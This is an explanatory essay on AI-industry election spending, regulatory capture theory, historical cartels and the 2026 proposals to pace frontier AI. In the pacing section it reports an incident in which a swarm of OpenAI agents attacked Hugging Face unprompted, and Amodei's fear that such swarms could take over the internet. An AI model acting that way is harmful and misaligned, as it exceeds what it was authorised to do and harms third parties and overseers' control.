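Lobbying officials costs less than influencing elections. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Leading the Future later spent more than four times the 2024 amount on one primary. AI companies and investors also donated to President Trump's inauguration. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) claims that the industry's early spending on the new administration clearly gained it influence over policy. The Center campaigns for limits on political money, and its claim is difficult to test because Trump might have favoured light regulation anyway.

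### What the money achieved

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. The two networks spent [$21.3 million] supporting or opposing him, over 40% of the $50.7 million they put into all the primaries (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, even though Public First, which supported him, outspent Leading the Future by more than half. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

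Leading the Future had kept an opponent out of Congress, and other candidates could see that it was willing to spend $8 million against one person. But the victory also hurt the group. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days that June, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the other side's spending.

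Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's two committees spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

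This makes the win rates in the table misleading. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning can expect about 39 wins without having changed any result. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that in races where money could have made a difference, most of the AI and crypto groups' spending supported losers. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost. But it supported two winners who had each led work on a major state AI law, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California.

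Public opinion was a large obstacle to the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Many things besides AI affect an election, so Graham's defeat doesn't prove that the industry's support hurt her, but it does suggest that money has less effect on an issue voters care about than on one they have never heard of. A family with a data centre planned next door has a reason to pay attention, unlike Olson's customers, who had only $1.50 at stake.

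The donors may also have bought more than the election results show. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The donors evidently cared more about having friends in both parties than about which party won. A member of Congress who received such help may be more willing to take a donor's call.

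Access of this kind is most useful for stopping laws. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible presidential veto, so an opponent can stop it at any one of these stages. An industry that is content with existing law can therefore often keep it even when the candidates it supports lose many elections.

But donors can't rely on the gratitude of the candidates they help. McAdams won, and he favours federal guardrails for AI. Donalds backed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the rest can't yet be judged by their votes. Parties can also change the rules. In November the Democratic National Committee presented a plan that would require presidential candidates to pledge to disown certain super PAC advertisements to take part in its 2028 debates.

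### Rockefeller's fortune and Musk's

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei put Rockefeller's wealth at about 2% of American GDP in his day. He wrote that the same share would now be about $600 billion, less than the roughly $700 billion Elon Musk already had. He concluded that wealth was already more concentrated than ever before, even though most of AI's economic effect was still to come.

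Musk's $700 billion is about 2.3% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion a year, so the conversion is correct. It is less certain that he has overtaken Rockefeller. A common estimate puts Rockefeller's fortune at about $900 million in 1913, when GDP was about $39 billion. That is also 2.3%, so on these figures the two men were about level. Neither owned 2.3% of the nation's wealth, which is several times larger than its annual output.

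Krugman (2026) claims more broadly in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that wealth at the top is far more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age, Rockefeller's era. This claim concerns the richest people as a group, so it could be true even if Musk is no richer than Rockefeller was by this measure.

The same comparison works for political spending. American GDP in 1896 was roughly $15 billion, so Standard's $250,000 was about one part in 60,000. The same share today would be about $500 million. Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, almost four times as much as the two AI networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that about $224 million of it went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

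Musk's spending also shows why market concentration is a poor guide to political spending. His company SpaceX has only about 3% of cloud sales, and its Grok models compete with those of larger developers, so a merger authority that looked only at market shares in AI would have little reason to notice him. Yet the $445 million he spent was less than 0.07% of a $700 billion fortune, and he could spend the same amount on each of the next ten elections and still have more than 99% of his money.

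## Whether regulation restrains large firms or protects them

When Anthropic backed stronger AI safeguards in the 2026 campaigns, critics suspected it of trying to hold back its competitors. The suspicion makes economic sense, because a rule that raises a large firm's costs can still benefit the firm by raising its rivals' costs more.

### Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had previously assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public. When a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public, this is usually called regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler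 never used the phrase in the article.

Even the largest firm lacks a government's power to coerce. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from government: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new competitors, limits on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. Cash is less attractive because it draws in newcomers. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and Stigler thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry as the quotas, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

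Stigler tested the theory on trucks, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. Railroads lost the most freight to trucks on short journeys, so he expected states with short rail hauls to set stricter weight limits for trucks, and they did. Where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer, the limit for a four-wheel truck was about 2,900 pounds higher. Limits were also higher in states with more farm trucks and better roads, so the railroads were not the only group with influence.

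Stigler's theory of regulation is harder to disprove. He accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industry they cover, but said his theory explained these too, because another group might have more political power. If every rule can be explained by saying that whoever benefited had more power, no rule can contradict the theory. It is testable only if it predicts which group will win. Evidence against a prediction that the industry will win would include regulation that lowers its profits, new firms that keep entering after the rules take effect, or a law that passes mainly with the votes of the industry's opponents.

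Some of Stigler's own results were weak. He expected large and urban occupations to get licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates for 11 occupations were not statistically significant. According to a critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, he overclaimed when he said that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

Under Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, the largest firm does not necessarily benefit most. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. An industry can therefore capture its regulator without becoming more concentrated.

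### The Interstate Commerce Act

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first major federal regulatory agency, to regulate the railroads. Historians had generally thought that farmers and other shippers demanded the law and the railroads resisted it. In a 1965 book, the historian Gabriel Kolko claimed instead that the railroads were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation from 1877 to 1916". Their own rate agreements kept collapsing, and he thought they wanted the government to stabilise rates for them. They also preferred one federal regulator to the states, which they considered stricter and harder to influence.

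Kolko's position was less extreme than that quotation suggests. Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, notes that Kolko conceded two points: the railroads did not deliberately start the movement for regulation, and no law could have passed without shippers' support. But Kolko argued that the shippers were divided, so the railroads could always find some who would back the law they wanted.

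The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 fits poorly with the theory that the railroads wrote it. It banned the pools that railroads used to avoid price wars. It also barred them from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Such charges had been common. Several railroads competed for freight between Chicago and the East Coast, but a small town along the way often had only one line and paid close to a monopoly price.

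Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, concluded that the Interstate Commerce Act benefited both railroads and other groups, notably shippers who sent goods short distances. Their companion paper, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987), explained how the rule on short journeys could have helped both these shippers and the railroads. The shippers' rates fell, and the railroads may have gained because they were less tempted to cut long-distance rates.

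Suppose a railroad carries 100 tons between two cities and 50 tons from the towns between them, all at $7 a ton. If it cuts the long-distance rate to $6.50, it wins another 10 tons. It loses $50 on its existing long-distance freight but takes in $65 from the new freight, so the cut pays if the extra tons cost little to carry. Under the Act, it would also have to charge the towns $6.50. If the towns shipped no more than before, the railroad would lose another $25, and the cut would lose money overall. Competing railroads in the same position would have less reason to start a price war, even without a pool.

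Long-distance rates did rise after the Act, and short-distance rates fell. To find out whether the railroads gained overall, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast studied how share prices responded to the law. Investors appear to have expected short-distance shippers and some railroads to gain, mainly railroads with a lot of short-distance traffic that had escaped strict state regulation. The share prices did not support the idea that the Act helped railroads collude.

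However, Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, found that a congressman's general political position predicted his votes on the railroads better than the economic interests of his district. In July 1886 the House chose the stricter of two bills by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederacy voted 57 to 4 for it, and without them it would have lost 77 to 100. Because the South was broadly hostile to large corporations, this vote supports the older view that opponents of monopoly were behind the Act, although the final law was a compromise with the Senate.

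The Commission began as a compromise, and its later record is also mixed. It gained effective control over rates in 1906, and in 1911 it refused the increases the railroads requested. But from 1935 it also licensed trucking companies, and licensing can protect established firms. Stigler's data show that the number of trucking companies in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although trucks carried far more freight.

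### What AT&T gave up and what it kept

The telephone company AT&T led the Bell System, which owned nearly every American telephone in 1894. When an important patent expired that year, about 6,000 independent companies started up, and by 1907 Bell's share had fallen to about half. Hundreds of towns had two networks, and customers of one could not call customers of the other. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, wanted a single network. He bought independents and refused to connect many of the rest until federal antitrust officials intervened in 1913.

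AT&T avoided a lawsuit by sending the attorney general a letter on 19 December 1913. The letter became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the vice-president who signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes three promises and their limits:

| What AT&T promised | What it kept |
|---|---|
| To sell its stake of about 30% in Western Union, the main telegraph company | Its long-distance telephone business, in which Western Union was not a serious rival |
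| To stop buying competing telephone companies if the ICC objected | The companies it had already bought |
| To connect independent companies to its long-distance lines | Control of the whole call, which had to use Bell's wires and operators |

The connection worked only one way, applied only to exchanges more than 50 miles apart and cost an extra ten cents a call. President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, nevertheless found it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered to adjust to competition. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, called the agreement a cautionary tale about regulatory capture.

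Janson and Yoo, who studied the history of government control of the telephones, think the agreement deterred monopoly more than people generally believe. Figures in History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* give this view some support. Bell bought about 136,000 telephones from other companies in 1912, but only 89,000 in the three years from 1914 to 1916. But its purchases had dropped to 19,000 in 1913, before the agreement, so the threat of a lawsuit may have mattered more than the agreement itself.

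Officials weakened the restriction in 1917 by allowing Bell to buy a competing company if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. Bell sold slightly more telephones than it bought in 1918 and 1919, but these trades often left only one company in each town, so customers could no longer choose between two networks. The federal government took over the telephone system for a year from August 1918 and began merging local companies. Janson and Yoo consider the postmaster general, who ran the system, a significant force behind the return of monopoly.

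In 1921 Congress ended the restriction and let telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval. By 1934 the ICC had approved 271 of 274 requests. From 1922 to 1934 Bell bought about 961,000 telephones and sold 107,000. Its share of telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939, when it also had 98% of the long-distance wire. The purchases explain only part of this rise, since the net gain of 854,000 was about 6% of the telephones in the country in 1921. Bell must also have grown faster than the independents, perhaps partly in the towns where it had bought them out.

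### How price controls came to keep competitors out

Vail told shareholders in 1910 that competition and regulation were inconsistent. He wanted one regulated company that could avoid building duplicate networks and earn a steady return. AT&T would accept limits on its prices but face no rival.

Price regulation gave officials their own reason to accept this bargain. Suppose a telephone company has 75 subscribers in a city, who cost $2 a month each to serve, and 25 on farms, who cost $6 each. The total cost is $300, so a regulator who wants everyone to pay the same price sets it at $3. A newcomer could connect only the city and charge $2.50. If it took all the city subscribers, the existing company would have to charge each farmer $6 to cover its costs. The regulator has to keep the newcomer out to preserve the $3 price, even if the existing company never asks for protection.

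State commissions could refuse to let a second telephone company into a town. The Communications Act of 1934 also required companies to get a federal certificate before building a new interstate line. Stigler thought such certificates kept out competitors far better than anything a firm could do by itself. AT&T's monopoly survived an antitrust decree in 1956, and the government did not break it up until 1984.

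Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, blames nearly a century of regulation for denying telephone customers the benefits of competition. Defenders of the monopoly usually argue that one network is cheaper to build than two and more useful to everyone on it, so a single company would probably have won anyway. Janson and Yoo accept that these advantages may have contributed to the monopoly, but deny that they were the only cause. The independents' success before 1907 suggests Janson and Yoo are right, though many independents served towns that Bell had never wired.

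The certificates made it harder for the dominant firm's rivals to enter a market, but other rules have made room for competitors. Lipartito (2013), in *The Antimonopoly Tradition*, describes an 1889 Texas law that banned combinations in restraint of trade and stopped one company from owning shares in another. Farmers and ranchers had pressed for the law, but it also kept Standard Oil out of Texas long enough for local companies such as Texaco and Gulf to grow.

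### The charge that AI safety rules protect incumbents

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two months later, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build the strongest models, because people with full access to a model can do much more with it than people who use a restricted product. He preferred rules on harmful uses of AI to rules on who may develop it.

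The charge has since become common. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues more generally that the largest technology companies now shape the rules they operate under. But he also says they tend to see regulators and courts as obstacles to growth, which counts against the idea that they want strict rules.

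The full argument has three premises: compliance has fixed costs, incumbents help write the rules, and licences block new entrants.

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If it costs $10 million a year to test models, write reports and pay auditors, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a developer with $50 million spends 20%. The large developer may even profit from the rule. If the rule removes a rival that would have taken 1% of the large developer's sales, the developer keeps $100 million in revenue. At a 20% profit margin, that is worth $20 million, twice what it spent on compliance.

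Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two earlier examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires drug trials that established companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule may improve safety on balance and still reduce competition.

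Revenue can be a misleading measure of the burden of compliance costs on an AI developer. A new frontier developer may sell almost nothing while it spends billions of dollars of investors' money. If its largest training run costs $1 billion, spending $10 million on compliance adds 1% to that. The cost of computing power is a far bigger barrier to entry. Fixed compliance costs are a much greater problem for a small company that adapts existing models, or a university group that releases its own, if the same rules apply to them.

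Incumbents help write the rules, partly because legislators need their technical knowledge, but they don't always want strict ones. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues get attention, as a way for companies to shape policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. If they are right, the sign of capture would often be the absence of a law. Howard and the experts could each be right about different companies, since AI money supported both sides in the 2026 elections.

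Licensing is the most dangerous of the three for competition, because a developer that can't get a licence can't enter the market. America's airline regulator did not allow a single new major airline between 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. But licensing also has the least support of the three in recent American law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get the state's permission to build a model.

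### Exempting small developers

Legislators can answer much of the argument about fixed costs by exempting small companies. Illinois's SB 315 and the strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue would then pay nothing. If compliance cost $10 million, a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic, with revenues of tens of billions a year, would pay a small fraction of 1%.

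A revenue threshold gives a developer with revenue of $499 million a reason not to grow that year, since staying below it saves $10 million, though few companies would give up much growth to save 2%. The greater problem is that revenue doesn't measure danger. A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model and remain exempt. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company, but it might also cover a nonprofit that had been given the computing power and had no money for lawyers.

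The exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture but does not refute it. Large customers may insist that small suppliers follow the same rules anyway, and a later legislature could lower the threshold. But Stigler's example of oil quotas suggests that lawmakers often favour small firms when there are many of them, and a law that exempts almost every start-up would be an odd choice for OpenAI and Anthropic if they wanted to shut start-ups out.

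### The California bills and the White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on outside checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence.

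Neither proposal would have required a licence to develop AI. The early version of SB 813 offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. This is closer to the subsidies Stigler described than to control over entry, because new developers could also seek certification. But if certification were expensive, a small developer might be unable to afford it, and would then face lawsuits without a defence that its larger rivals had.

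Developers could also capture the certifiers. If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. Rules on auditors' independence, like those in AB 1405, reduce that risk. A company that wanted weak inspections would have little reason to support such rules unless it expected them to be easy to satisfy.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court and a new developer can ignore it, so it doesn't give the signatories the power to coerce their competitors, which Stigler thought industries wanted most from government.

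The accord could help the signatories in another way, if legislators took it as a reason not to pass a binding law. AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment was also a company's promise that took the place of an antitrust suit. But AT&T made it under the threat of being broken up, and its purchases of competitors fell for a time. The AI companies face no comparable penalty for breaking their promise. The accord could begin to keep out rivals if the government bought AI only from companies that had signed it, or if a later law made its terms conditions for doing business.

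### Why a company's support does not prove capture

A company may support a rule that does nothing to exclude its rivals. It may prefer one national law to fifty state laws, as the railroads did. It may expect some law to pass and want a say in the details. A rule can also let every company do something that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it acted alone. If a developer would lose its lead by spending a month on safety tests, it may skip them unless its rivals have to run them too. And the people who run the company may believe that the technology is dangerous.

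Historians face the same difficulty with Kolko's railroad executives. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* criticises him for reading too much into their acceptance of regulation. Railroads in the United States had always had a partly public character, so their executives could not have claimed that the government had no right to interfere. Their failure to protest is therefore weak evidence that they wanted regulation.

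Large firms' support for a rule is still some evidence that it protects them. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all proposed rules would mainly protect large firms, and that large firms support 80% of those and 40% of the others. Out of 100 proposed rules, they would support 40 that protect them and 20 that don't, so their support would raise the chance that a rule is protective from one in two to two in three. If they supported both kinds equally often, the chance would stay at one in two.

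Better evidence comes from what happens after a rule passes, such as whether new companies still enter the market and whether the largest ones become more profitable. Share prices can give an earlier indication, as they did for the railroads. If a strict AI law raised the value of the largest developers and made it harder for smaller ones to find investors, that would be a reason to suspect that the law protects large firms. But the largest developers might also rise in value because investors had expected an even stricter law.

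## Agreements among competitors that governments allowed

Competition can push firms into practices none of them wants, such as skipping safety tests, so a government may have good reason to let rivals agree to avoid them. But an agreement that serves the public can also raise the firms' profits, and officials usually know less about the industry than the firms do. The United States tried allowing such agreements across most of its economy in 1933.

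### The codes of 1933

In 1933 American output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend. President Franklin Roosevelt thought excessive competition had pushed down prices and wages, leaving workers with less to spend. In June, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act (NIRA), which suspended antitrust law for industries that adopted a "code of fair competition".

Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, describe how firms and workers negotiated each industry's code under the guidance of a new agency, the National Recovery Administration. The president approved a code only if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining with an independent union. By 1934, codes covered more than 500 industries, which accounted for nearly 80% of private employment outside farming.

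Every code set a minimum wage, and most also limited competition. The most common limit was a minimum price, which the industry's code authority often set, sometimes with an allowance for profit. Other codes restricted output, the working week or investment in new factories and equipment. Under an "open-price system", a firm that wanted to cut its price had to tell the code authority, which told the firm's rivals. The firm then had to wait while they tried to persuade it not to.

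So many customers and businesses complained that the government appointed a board to review the codes. The board found significant monopoly in all 16 manufacturing and energy codes it studied. It reported that monopolists could not have asked for anything better than the suspension of the antitrust laws.

On 27 May 1935, about three weeks before the codes were due to expire, the Supreme Court struck them down, ruling that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to make laws. The collusion continued anyway. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, complained that steel companies had sent him identical bids on 257 occasions in the following year. Some bids were 50% above foreign prices, so he gave a contract to German suppliers, but Roosevelt cancelled it under pressure from the steel companies and the steelworkers' union. The codes had given workers a share of the gains from collusion,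 so they had a reason to defend the companies.

### What the codes did to prices, wages and recovery

Cole and Ohanian's best evidence on prices comes from coal. Bituminous coal had a code, but anthracite companies and their miners failed to agree on one. Between February 1933 and June 1934, the price of bituminous coal rose by 18% relative to consumer services, while the price of anthracite fell by 15%. From 1933 to 1939, real wages relative to trend rose by 47% in bituminous coal and fell by 6% in anthracite. The comparison is imperfect because anthracite was mainly a heating fuel and was losing customers to oil and gas.

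The pattern was similar elsewhere. In 11 manufacturing industries, real wages averaged 25% higher in June 1936 than in February 1933. The codes can't explain every increase, since the government also devalued the dollar in these years, which made imported materials more expensive.

To estimate the policies' effect on the recovery, Cole and Ohanian modeled the economy from 1934 onward in two versions. In the competitive version, output was within 3% of trend by 1936. In the other, industries making up 32% of the economy could collude once they had agreed on wages with their workers, and output was still 13% below trend in 1939. Actual output that year was 27% below trend. Cole and Ohanian conclude that the policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and trend, though these figures imply about half for 1939 alone.

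In the model, output fell by only 3% when a quarter of industries colluded but workers had no bargaining power. It fell by about 14% when workers had nearly all the power, because firms then hired far fewer people at much higher wages. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much output falls when a cartel shares nothing with its workers.

A policy brief from the Levy Institute, an economics research centre in New York State, disputes the whole finding, arguing that the NIRA and the labour law that followed did not prolong the Depression and that public spending and jobs programmes mattered much more. Cole and Ohanian defend their work in Marginal Revolution's *Cole and Ohanian ask a good question about the Great Depression* (2011). They point out that hours worked per adult were 27% below their 1929 level in 1933 and still 21% below it in 1939. They argue that public spending should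 have raised output by putting people back to work, but most of the growth came from higher productivity.

That is a fair objection to the idea that spending brought about the recovery, but it doesn't show that the codes held employment down. Cole and Ohanian's model can't show this either. They chose its bargaining setting to make wages in the colluding industries 20% above normal. They assumed that wages would have been about normal without the policies, so if something else raised wages, they attributed that increase to the codes. The evidence that the codes raised prices is much better than the evidence about how much they delayed recovery.

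### Why agreements break down

Firms that are free to collude still have a reason to cheat. If all of them keep the price high, each does well, but one that secretly undercuts the others does better until they notice. Suppose a firm earns C in each period while everyone cooperates, D in the one period when it cheats, and N in each period after the agreement has broken down. Let δ be the weight it gives to a dollar of profit one period later, so that δ = 0.9 means the later dollar is worth 90 cents today. Cooperation pays if

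C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

If D is 18, C is 10 and N is 4, the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57. A firm with a weight of 0.6 values cooperation at 25 and cheating at 24, so it keeps to the agreement. With a weight of 0.5, it values cooperation at 20 and cheating at 22, so it cheats.

Cooperation is harder with more firms. In the simplest case, n equal firms share a monopoly's profit. A firm that cheats takes all of that profit for one period, and afterwards no firm makes a profit. Cooperation can then last only if each firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 1 − 1/n dollars or more today, which is 50 cents for two firms and 90 cents for ten. This is one reason economists expect more collusion in concentrated markets.

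Slow detection also encourages cheating. If rivals take twice as long to notice, each period lasts twice as long and the firm's weight is squared. A weight of 0.7 becomes 0.49, below the threshold of 0.57 in the example. Cartels therefore put a lot of effort into monitoring. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes how members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s exchanged monthly sales figures. At the end of the year, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy acid from one that had sold less. Makers of cartonboard in Europe reported their orders and output to a Swiss company, Fides, which sent back the combined totals.

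### How long cartels last

In 1964 Stigler argued that secret cheating tends to destroy cartels. Levenstein and Suslow surveyed the research and found only limited support for this. In studies of many cartels, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. In 19 industries with detailed case studies, the median duration was six years, but a few long-lived cartels raised the mean to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down, while three railroad cartels in the American Midwest averaged less than two years.

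These figures probably don't represent all cartels. Some of the samples contain only cartels that prosecutors caught, and some cartels continued on paper long after they had stopped affecting prices.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating sometimes ends cartels, but that new competitors and failed bargaining end them more often. High prices attract outsiders, as happened with the Sugar Trust. When demand or costs change, members have to renegotiate their shares and may not agree. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein 2011) found that international cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. In the formula, the threat of punishment deters cheating, so a cartel that has to carry out the threat is already in trouble.

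Governments can make cartels last longer. Japanese export cartels that had the state's active support lasted ten years on average. According to one study that Levenstein and Suslow cite, American steel companies operating under their National Industrial Recovery Act code learned how to collude without it.

### How Western Europe turned against cartels

The NIRA was an exception to American antitrust law, but in Europe cartels were legal and popular until the Second World War. *Monopoly Menace* (Hewitt 2024) reports that by the eve of the war experts counted more than 1,000 agreements regulating nearly half of world trade. After the First World War, governments, industrialists, the League of Nations and even socialists had supported cartels to stabilise markets. They also hoped that companies which shared out markets across borders would help keep the peace. Supporters met at the League's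 World Economic Conference in Geneva in 1927.

Outsiders could not easily check whether the cartels were doing any good. International cartels had no clear legal status and negotiated in private. In 1938 the United States Tariff Commission complained that it could not analyse the effectiveness of the international steel cartel because so many of the cartel's agreements were wholly or partly secret.

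Some economists and parts of the left warned about cartels in the 1930s, but Hewitt finds that they had little influence until the war. Cartels then became associated with Nazi Germany, and new political movements, such as the French Resistance and the German Christian Democrats, brought the critics' ideas into postwar planning. The European Coal and Steel Community, which began European integration in 1951, had rules against cartels from the start. In 1957 West Germany adopted its own cartel law, and the Treaty of Rome gave the new European Economic Community a common competition law.

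### The proposals to slow AI development

In 2026 people at the leading AI companies asked for a new kind of coordination in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which attracted over 1,100 signatures. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories, and quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace".

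Amodei (2026) set out a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei wants to limit how fast AI models become more capable. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic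 countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without endorsing any particular policy. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the White House Accord that he and six companies signed that month dealt with internal controls and audits. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

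Evaluators matter so much to the plan because a developer could gain a great deal by cheating. If secretly breaking the agreement could put a developer far ahead, D in the formula might be 100 instead of 18, which would raise the threshold from 0.57 to 0.94. Its rivals might be unable to punish it afterwards. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Each company would need to find out about cheating within weeks, before the cheat's lead became too large.

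### How competition law applies

American courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A March 2026 Lawfare article proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has also asked the agencies for clearer guidance on joint work such as safety testing.

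A joint slowdown is much harder to defend than shared tests, because it directly limits what the companies offer their customers. It might be illegal even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

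Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Congress could make an exemption unnecessary by setting the limits itself, since companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a law.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the companies inside it

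Unlike a price agreement, which benefits its members at their customers' expense, a safety agreement can benefit people outside it. Suppose that rushing out a model earns a developer an extra $1 billion but creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the developer has to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, so it rushes. An agreement that stopped every developer from rushing would prevent far more harm than it cost them in profit.

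The same agreement could still make the members richer. Developers spend large sums on training because their rivals do, and a limit on progress would let all of them spend less. Some NIRA codes similarly restricted investment in new factories and equipment. Customers would wait longer for better models, and price indexes would not capture that loss.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the rules Amodei wants. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder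 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even independence from the companies would not be enough, because an outside monitor can help a harmful agreement work as well as a good one, as Fides shows.

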